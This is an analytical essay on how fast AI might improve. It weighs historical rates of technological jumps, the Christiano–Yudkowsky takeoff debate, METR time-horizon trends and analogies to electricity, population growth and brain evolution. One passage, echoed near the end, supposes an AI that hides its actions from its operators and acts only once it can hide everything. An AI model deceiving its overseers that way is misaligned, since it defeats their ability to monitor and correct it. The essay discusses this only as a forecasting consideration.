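Jumps were most common in features of a product that were not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Including the less robust jumps, these 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per weight, but the researchers found no clear sign that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of ten years. Chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of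 trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### How far to trust the count

The AI Impacts team went looking for jumps, so its figures overstate how often an ordinary technology has one, and the team treats them as something like an upper bound. The data are also poorest for some of the biggest apparent jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but possibly only because records of earlier gins are missing. The team did not count such cases as robust.

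The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. Measured against an exponential curve, the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not continue along that curve, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build one larger than the *Great Eastern*.

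In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology, whose editors had no reason to favour jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Sempere considered 12 of the jumps big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which left 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 per cent. The guess has some support, because AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered likely to have had a big jump, and had found large, robust jumps in three.

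Both approaches give a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade, for a large, robust jump in a given technology. They aren't fully independent, because Sempere borrowed the idea of a third from AI Impacts' results. The 0.1 per cent figure also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts averaged the rates of the individual trends. Pooling the years from all the trends gives only about 0.02 per cent a year, because a few trends cover thousands of years with hardly any data.

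Large, robust jumps were rare, but they supplied 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. They might depend on the amount of progress made rather than the time passed, though the record gives this idea little support. The rate of jumps has not obviously risen since 1800, and seven of the nine robust ones since 1900 had happened by 1960. If the idea is right, a rate per year is the wrong kind to use for a fast-moving field, and a field that fits a century of ordinary progress into ten years should have nearly a 10 per cent chance of a large, robust jump.

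### From a count to a forecast

Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move a prior of 1 per cent. Imagine 10,000 cases in which someone watches a technology for ten years, with a large jump in 100 of them. Suppose a warning sign appears beforehand in 50 per cent of the cases with a jump and 5 per cent of those without one, so it is ten times as likely when a jump is coming. It will appear in 50 cases that lead to a jump and 495 that don't, so anyone who sees it should put the chance of a jump at 50/545, or about 9 per cent.

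If the sign were a hundred times likelier when a jump is coming, it would appear in 50 cases with a jump and about 50 without, and the chance would be about 50 per cent. Even evidence that strong would leave the forecaster undecided. But a different period gives a different prior, and that matters as much as the evidence:

| Period of the forecast | Prior | Evidence 10 times likelier before a jump | Evidence 100 times likelier |
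|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Ten years | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| The technology's whole history | 10% | 53% | 92% |

Sempere raised the last of these priors from 10 to about 30 per cent for AI, partly because the language model GPT-3 may have been a jump. Justifying that increase would take evidence about four times as likely if a jump is coming as if one is not. Sempere calls the adjustment unprincipled and expects more thought would change it.

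### Is a feedback loop evidence of a coming jump?

A warning sign is useful only if it appears less often when nothing is about to happen. In the example, if the sign appeared in all 10,000 cases, seeing it would leave the chance at 1 per cent. Feedback loops are close to being a sign that appears in every case. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which discusses AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, makes this objection to the intelligence explosion. It argues that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else.

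Grace also does not attribute any of the ten large jumps to a technology that sped up its own improvement. The closest case is the *Great Eastern*, a record-breaking ship that laid the second transatlantic cable and so helped another technology break a record. But an ordinary ship had laid the first cable eight years earlier.

A loop that no longer needs people would be a much rarer sign, but we can't estimate how much rarer from the historical record, which contains no such cases. Sempere notes that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research. A forecaster can therefore treat the two situations separately. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI takes over AI research in the next ten years, and a 20 per cent chance of a large jump if it does. If people stay in charge of the research, the historical 1 per cent applies. The overall chance is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6 per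 cent. Only 0.6 of those 8.6 points come from the historical rate. The rest come from the forecaster's views on automated research, and changing those views would change the answer far more than any correction to the data on bridges and ships.

Even a very strong loop might not cause a jump. AI Impacts notes that each step in an intelligence explosion might be only a little faster than the last, in which case the explosion would be an acceleration. The prior for an acceleration is much higher than for a jump. In a quick check, Grace found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. For example, the maximum brightness of artificial light rose by about half a per cent a year until the 1940s and by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years.

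In 14 of those 15 trends, a sharp change in the rate of progress coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect unusually fast progress in the years after it as well.

### The slightly worse machine that comes first

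In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote and debate at length, Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect continuity that doesn't rely on counting past jumps. He wrote that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would change the world almost as much, so the more powerful one would arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

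The argument depends on people pursuing profits. If investors would pay for a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth paying half as much for one that could only transform it. AI Impacts illustrates this with guns. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres a second, and one that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. The first gun to pass 500 would be a jump in speed, but its price would have risen almost as much as its usefulness. This fits the finding that jumps were rarer in what people mainly wanted from a product than in its other features.

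Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He writes in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, but his opponents think something will make those systems far less useful.

Growth in world output has nearly always met a general version of this test. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases it found were one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this standard the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

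Growth can pass this test and still be extremely fast. Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent this year, an ordinary rate, and the growth rate rises by half every year after that. It reaches 10 per cent in the fourth year, 34 per cent in the seventh and 115 per cent in the tenth. Christiano would call this slow, because output doubles over years four to seven, before it first doubles in a single year, the tenth.

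The AI researcher Richard Ngo writes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that progress in Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view. In Tom Davidson's model, which belongs to the same gradual school, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes but is no place to ski. Christiano isn't certain of even this much continuity, and gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

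### When the slightly worse machine is useless

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version usually exists but doubts that it is worth nearly as much. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. A system with 19 of 20 necessary ideas may have far less than 95 per cent of the complete system's ability, because the last idea makes the others work together.

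His main example is the human brain. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological equipment but have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the human brain as much like a chimpanzee's but three or four times larger. It suggests that AI may lack one component, such as long-term memory, and may improve suddenly once someone adds it.

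Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they should pick up any easy source of general ability early, while the rest of the system is still weak. Yudkowsky says this explains away the best evidence. He argues that whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change brought many abilities at once, so such changes must exist. Both can be right, because the human case shows that such a change is possible, but not that companies testing thousands of designs for usefulness would come across it late.

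Some thresholds depend on things outside the technology. Yudkowsky notes that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes months. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators might do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. If it became able to hide everything, it might act, so a small improvement in ability could change its behaviour abruptly. The gun argument is weaker here because nobody is buying the ability to deceive operators, so no market would have driven up its price in advance.

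Christiano also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that a chain reaction behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 others than when it leads to 0.999. The mathematics is correct, but how sudden the change is also depends on how long each round takes. At 1.001, a reaction needs 693 rounds to double. That takes less than a second if each round lasts a thousandth of a second, but 173 years if each round means training a new model for three months. A self-improvement loop therefore has to get well past its threshold, or run much faster than it does now, before its growth looks explosive.

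A concentrated project can also produce a jump by spending far more than anyone has before, as the Manhattan Project did. Radar improved step by step during the Second World War, but state funding made the steps so fast that Sempere counts it as a jump. AI has less room for this kind of jump than explosives had. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated in 2020 that a secret $1 trillion project would cost ten thousand times as much as the largest known AI projects. But computing for the largest models was growing so quickly that such a project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend.

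### Measuring AI's jumps in years

The same measure applies to AI's recent acceleration. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old pace on the company's own capabilities index. After a year at that pace, a developer is one year ahead of its old trend. It would need ten years to get ten years ahead, which is the smallest lead that AI Impacts records. Even then, no single model would be a jump, because with a new model every three months, each would bring six months of progress at the old pace and so arrive three months early. After two fast advances in a row, AI Impacts would usually treat the higher pace as a new trend.

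Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in fields that normally move fast. A tenfold gain equals 116 years of progress in a field that grows by 2 per cent a year, but only one year in a field that grows tenfold annually. METR's time horizons show how much this matters for AI. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR timed experts on software tasks such as debugging code and training small AI models, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, often 50 per cent.

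For several years, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Ten years of progress at that rate would multiply them by about 145,000, so a model that jumped ten years ahead would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about seventy years of full-time work. No test contains such a task. An AI could make an enormous leap and still fall far short of ten years of progress, so the absence of ten-year jumps in AI is much less reassuring than their absence in, for example, the speed of ships.

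Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, doubling about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026. After two years at that rate, they were about ten times longer than the old trend predicted, which puts AI about two years ahead of that trend. The post attributed much of this to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and expected the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had become a large part of their spending on computation.

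The change is less clear when the standard is 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. A reader of the post pointed out that horizons at 80 per cent seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, improve quickly for a while, and return to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. That would be a temporary burst rather than a lasting acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50 per cent but only one hour at 80. The two horizons used to rise together, so the gap may mean that measurement noise has inflated the 50 per cent figures.

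Todd also looked at Mythos Preview, which made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. That puts it four months ahead of trend, or three if we count to a full release a month later. Both leads are tiny by historical standards. Other analysts converted the same scores to Epoch AI's public index and found Mythos roughly on trend for the industry, perhaps because Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Todd considered METR's test at 80 per cent reliability a key check, because a horizon of about six hours would also amount to six months of progress in two, and the test could measure it. At 50 per cent reliability, Todd's estimate was about 40 hours, which was too long for the test to measure because its longest task took 30.

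Some people expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. A commenter on METR's original post, *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, suggests that each doubling might take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first took seven months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. The commenter argues that an AI able to do ten-year tasks almost perfectly would be unlikely to fail at 160-year ones. A reader of Todd's article disagrees, because being able to handle tasks lasting several weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to guide a huge project for years.

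### Smooth on the inside, sudden on the outside

Outsiders can measure only the models that a company lets them see. Suppose that a company releases a model and then keeps its successors to itself for a year, while building a new one every three months. The table counts progress in months at the old pace:

| Months since the last release | Best internal model, old pace | Best internal model, twice the pace | Best public model |
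|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| 12, after the new release | 12 | 24 | 12 or 24 |

If the company had kept its old pace, users would get a year of progress in one day. It would feel sudden, but AI Impacts would not count it as a jump, because the new model would be no better than the old trend predicted for that date. If the company had doubled its pace, the public would see a model a year ahead of trend. The staff would have seen four ordinary improvements, each three months early, and would have known about the acceleration for most of the year.

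Something like this has already affected how we read Anthropic's record, where only the scores of unreleased models ruled out a single jump with no change of slope. A commenter on Sempere's post goes further, doubting that continuity is a useful idea if only a few specialists can see it, and asks whether the growth of large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

Economic statistics can hide gradual progress too, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues. If AI began by producing a thousandth of world output and its contribution grew tenfold every year, about as fast as Todd reports for Anthropic's revenue, while everything else grew by 3 per cent, total output would grow by 4 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. In the fourth year it would grow more than fivefold, even though AI's growth rate had stayed the same.

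Christiano's argument assumes that companies sell the slightly worse system, or at least put it to work in the wider economy. A company that uses its best models mainly to build better ones gives up some of those early profits, and the models' effect on world output stays small until it releases them. Outsiders should therefore expect more jumps in public AI than the historical record suggests, even if progress inside the companies is smooth.

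## Which period of history is the right comparison

Counting past jumps treats bridges, ships and explosives as equally good guides to AI. Most people who argue about self-improving AI compare it to a single episode, and what they mean by "continuous with history" depends on which one they choose. Someone who starts with electricity expects AI to change the economy slowly, because factories took decades to make good use of electric power. Someone who starts with population growth sees acceleration as the normal pattern, because the human population grew faster as it got larger. Someone who starts with the evolution of the human brain can see it as normal for a modest change in design to produce new abilities.

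### The forty years that factories needed

The best-known case for comparing AI to electricity comes from Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades, because a discovery changes the economy only after people have turned it into products and reorganised their work around them. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages:

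| Stage | Example from programming | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Studies of how much users gain | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
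| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages, because developers learn from how a technology performs in use. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop partly because they had to be improved through driving on real roads.

The history of factories shows why adaptation takes longest. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the whole network turned all day, however few machines were working, and how one breakdown could stop a roomful of machines.

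Electric motors entered factories in the early 1880s. At first, owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could remove the overhead shafts. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. By 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors made up about 78 per cent of American manufacturers' capacity for driving machinery.

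Part of the delay came from the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after about 1914. But David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of it to the old factories, which still worked too well to be worth replacing. When owners built new ones in the 1920s, productivity surged. For three decades, output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

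A forecaster who takes electricity as the model should expect a long wait, but shouldn't treat the wait as a sign that little will happen. In 1910, electric motors had hardly affected American productivity. The surge came later and, according to David and Wright, began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

### What a laboratory can change by itself

Narayanan applied this view to self-improvement in his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology. He argues that full RSI, humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence are separate developments, and that none of the four implies any of the others. Many AI researchers instead treat full RSI as the start of a sequence that leads almost automatically to the other three. An AI system could build a faster successor and still lack human creativity. Today's models could transform the economy over a couple of decades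 even if they stopped improving, as companies made them reliable and connected them to existing systems. Superintelligence would also face limits that no laboratory can remove. Clinical trials of a new treatment often take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, and nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

He is right that the four are logically separate, but one can make another much more likely without guaranteeing it. Slow trials also delay new drugs more than they limit how many can arrive at once. If AI designed a hundred good drugs at once, the first patients might still wait ten years, but medicine could then advance further in one year than it now does in many, provided that hospitals could run that many trials.

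In a 2025 guide to their views, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't overcome bottlenecks in the outside world by improving its own design. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves RSI.

Critics reply that AI may spread much faster than electricity did, because people can start using it without a new building or their employer's permission. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced the AI 2027 scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion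 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. They add that, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried one on any given day.

These figures are too old to show how far AI has spread now, but they show why the two sides can disagree about the same profession. One side counts everyone who uses the tool, while the other asks what they use it for. Narayanan's keynote has newer evidence for slow adoption. Over about two years, the accuracy of AI agents on his team's tests rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

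*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the comparison itself. It argues that slow adoption shows how institutions behave and may show little about the technology they are adopting. Earlier technologies gave human minds better tools, whereas AI does the thinking. Karpathy's point that computers were also labour weakens that contrast, but neither computers nor electric motors took over inventing their successors.

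The most important reply for RSI is that slow adoption outside an AI company need not slow a feedback loop inside it. AI Futures Project points out that AI companies face little regulation, are unusually good at using AI, and already apply their newest models to their own research. Makers of electric motors had to wait for customers to rebuild their factories, but an AI company can reorganize its own work around each new model, as Anthropic did when it handed more of its research to Claude during 2026.

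How far a company could get alone is less clear. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as a basic difference between the two camps. In AI 2027, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to require going back and forth between research and practical use. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that isolation would be hard to sustain because training the largest models costs so much that investors will eventually want revenue, and because customer use produces data and exposes a model's weaknesses.

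Slow adoption would therefore weaken the parts of the loop that depend on money and data, but would have much less effect on the part where better software helps to find better software. The need for data could also shrink. AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because AI learned inefficiently rather than because of any fixed limit. Nobody knows how soon AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager, and we can't work it out from the history of factories.

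### When more people meant more ideas

For most of history, economic growth led to larger populations rather than higher incomes, because population rose until food ran short again. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines this with the fact that everyone can benefit from one person's idea, as when one village copies another's plough without depriving it of anything. A larger population produces more ideas, and the better techniques that result feed a still larger population.

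Suppose that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population. If technology determines how many people the land can feed, the population's growth rate rises and falls with technology's. Together these assumptions give

d*P*/d*t* = *c* × *P*²

where *P* is the population and *c* is a constant. If we measure progress by population, the loop strength is 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. DeLong (1998) lists Kremer's population estimates, from which we can work out average growth rates:

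| Period | Population at the start | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

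Larger populations mostly grew faster, though the relationship is loose over such long periods. Growth slowed in the first millennium AD, and from the first row of the table to the last, the growth rate rose about sixtyfold while the population rose more than six hundredfold.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the rest of the world at the end of the last ice age. The regions that began with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This test doesn't require adding up a world total, but it has only a handful of cases, and the regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

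World output shows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* observes that the larger the human economy has become, the faster it has doubled on average. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Patel contrasted this long record with Karpathy's steady 2 per cent growth.

### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, describes the same history as a series of steps. In each "mode", the world economy doubles at a constant pace until a much faster mode takes over. Hanson's estimates of the doubling times give these ratios:

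| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Times as fast as the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

If the next mode were 144 to 246 times as fast as industry, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. This assumes that the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years, the pace it would reach in Hanson's model once industry dominated completely. But output took 19 years to double up to 2019. Using 19 years instead, industry is only about 48 times as fast as farming, and by the same reasoning the next doubling time would be between one and five months. Both estimates rest on two past transitions, and Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

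Hanson also estimated how suddenly each mode took over. Farming could replace hunting, so the change was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, because factory workers still needed food, and this made the Industrial Revolution smoother. By analogy, growth would speed up gradually if an economy run by AI still needed people for some essential steps, but the change could be much sharper if it didn't.

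On Kremer's curve, growth should have kept rising, so the slowdown since the 1960s needs an explanation. On Hanson's account, a new growth mode normally follows a long period of steady growth, so two centuries of growth near 2 per cent are no evidence that the next mode won't arrive.

Choosing between them is difficult because the early figures are poor. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, finds only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run. One is by the economist Angus Maddison, whose estimates for the years before 1500 rely heavily on a population atlas from 1978. The other is by DeLong, who starts from Kremer's population figures, so his output series can't independently support Kremer's theory. A modeller commenting on *Does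 economic history point toward a singularity* argues that if a model is just a curve plus random error, any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, will fit the data.

### What ended the population loop

The more serious objection is that the loop stopped working as people got richer and had fewer children. Better technology no longer led to ever faster growth in the number of inventors. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that the economy could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility, but that this limit might not apply if machines could do people's work.

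AI researchers would restore the link from better technology to more researchers, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Chips would then be a fixed resource that better ideas can stretch further, as land was for farmers. An improvement of a given size may even have increased the number of farmers by more than it would increase the number of AI researchers. Suppose that doubling the number of people on the same land raises the harvest by only 59 per cent. Farming techniques that are 26 per cent better would then let the land feed twice as many people (1.59 × 1.26 ≈ 2), whereas algorithms that are 26 per cent better would let the same chips run only 26 per cent more AI researchers.

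With those numbers, growth on fixed land could keep accelerating even if ideas got harder to find at up to three times the rate that would stop acceleration on fixed chips. The farmers' loop was much slower because new inventors had to grow up first. Kremer's simple equation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Bloom and colleagues found almost everywhere they looked. The population record is therefore good reason to think that a loop of this kind can accelerate, but whether AI's loop would do so depends on the same uncertain elasticities as before.

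### The gap between apes and humans

Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans goes back much further. Brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but the human line separated from the chimpanzee line only six or seven million years ago. Natural selection was no faster or more sophisticated in that time than before, so Yudkowsky concludes that a little more design work on a mind can enormously increase its abilities.

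Christiano's reply, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, would also explain why the change came so late and so fast. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would have had no more offspring, so easy improvements went unused until our ancestors' way of life made them valuable. Similarly, a carmaker that has always designed for comfort will improve its lap times a great deal in its first year of racing. AI developers are more like a team that has always raced, which will improve less because it has already made the easy changes.

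Narayanan doubts that biology explains human power. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he says that people today would seem superintelligent to somebody from the ancient past because we have more learning and better tools, although our brains are no better. Hanson's figures partly support him. People with brains like ours have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time the economy grew extremely slowly. The human brain made later growth possible but did not cause rapid growth when it appeared.

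Human abilities may not be close to the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. In a reply quoted by AI as Normal Technology, Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project argues that nothing on the African savannah rewarded our ancestors for forecasting as well as possible, so there is no reason to think that evolution made humans that good at it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds the example of predicting protein shapes, where human methods levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

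Evolution has another weakness as a precedent for recursive self-improvement. Larger brains did not make natural selection any better at designing brains, whereas better AI might make AI research more effective. The human case is evidence that a change of design can have a large effect, but it is weak evidence about whether each improvement would help produce the next. It is also a single case, and one we were almost certain to observe, because only a species that has made such a leap can ask how often they happen.

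### Which features should decide the choice?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) finds that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts about AI. It identifies three underlying questions: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how long a period a forecaster should consider, and whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that appear as technology advances. Progress stagnates if the bottlenecks grow faster, stays steady if the two keep pace, and heads towards a singularity if innovations come faster.

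They also give examples of people extending a curve and getting it badly wrong. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake by fitting an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the number of internet users. Modis expected usage to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90 per cent.

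Fisher and Severini say that answers to their three questions "are not liable to scientific proof". That seems right about the next few centuries but too pessimistic about the next few years of AI research. Loop strength measures whether improvements outpace the difficulty of finding more, and better data from AI companies could help estimate it more precisely.

Forecasters can also choose a comparison by asking what limits the thing they want to forecast, and whether AI can produce more of that limiting factor. Over the next several years, economic growth will depend largely on how quickly companies, hospitals and regulators change the way they work. AI can't simply produce those changes, so the history of electricity is a sensible guide to national productivity. AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help cut red tape, which would weaken the comparison, but only after superintelligence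 exists.

Progress inside an AI company has depended heavily on researchers, and AI may be able to supply them. The population loop is the closest precedent if a shortage of researchers is the main constraint. If experiments limit progress more than researchers do, adding AI researchers will achieve little, and the AI loop will fail for much the same reason the population loop did when wealth stopped producing larger families.

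The evolution of the brain is most relevant to abilities that no developer is trying to produce, such as deceiving a model's operators. Christiano's reply is stronger for programming and mathematics, where companies look for every easy improvement.

AI research and the wider economy can follow different historical precedents at the same time. Research at an AI company could speed up the way population growth once did, while national productivity barely rises, as was the case in 1910, when electric motors were already spreading through American factories.
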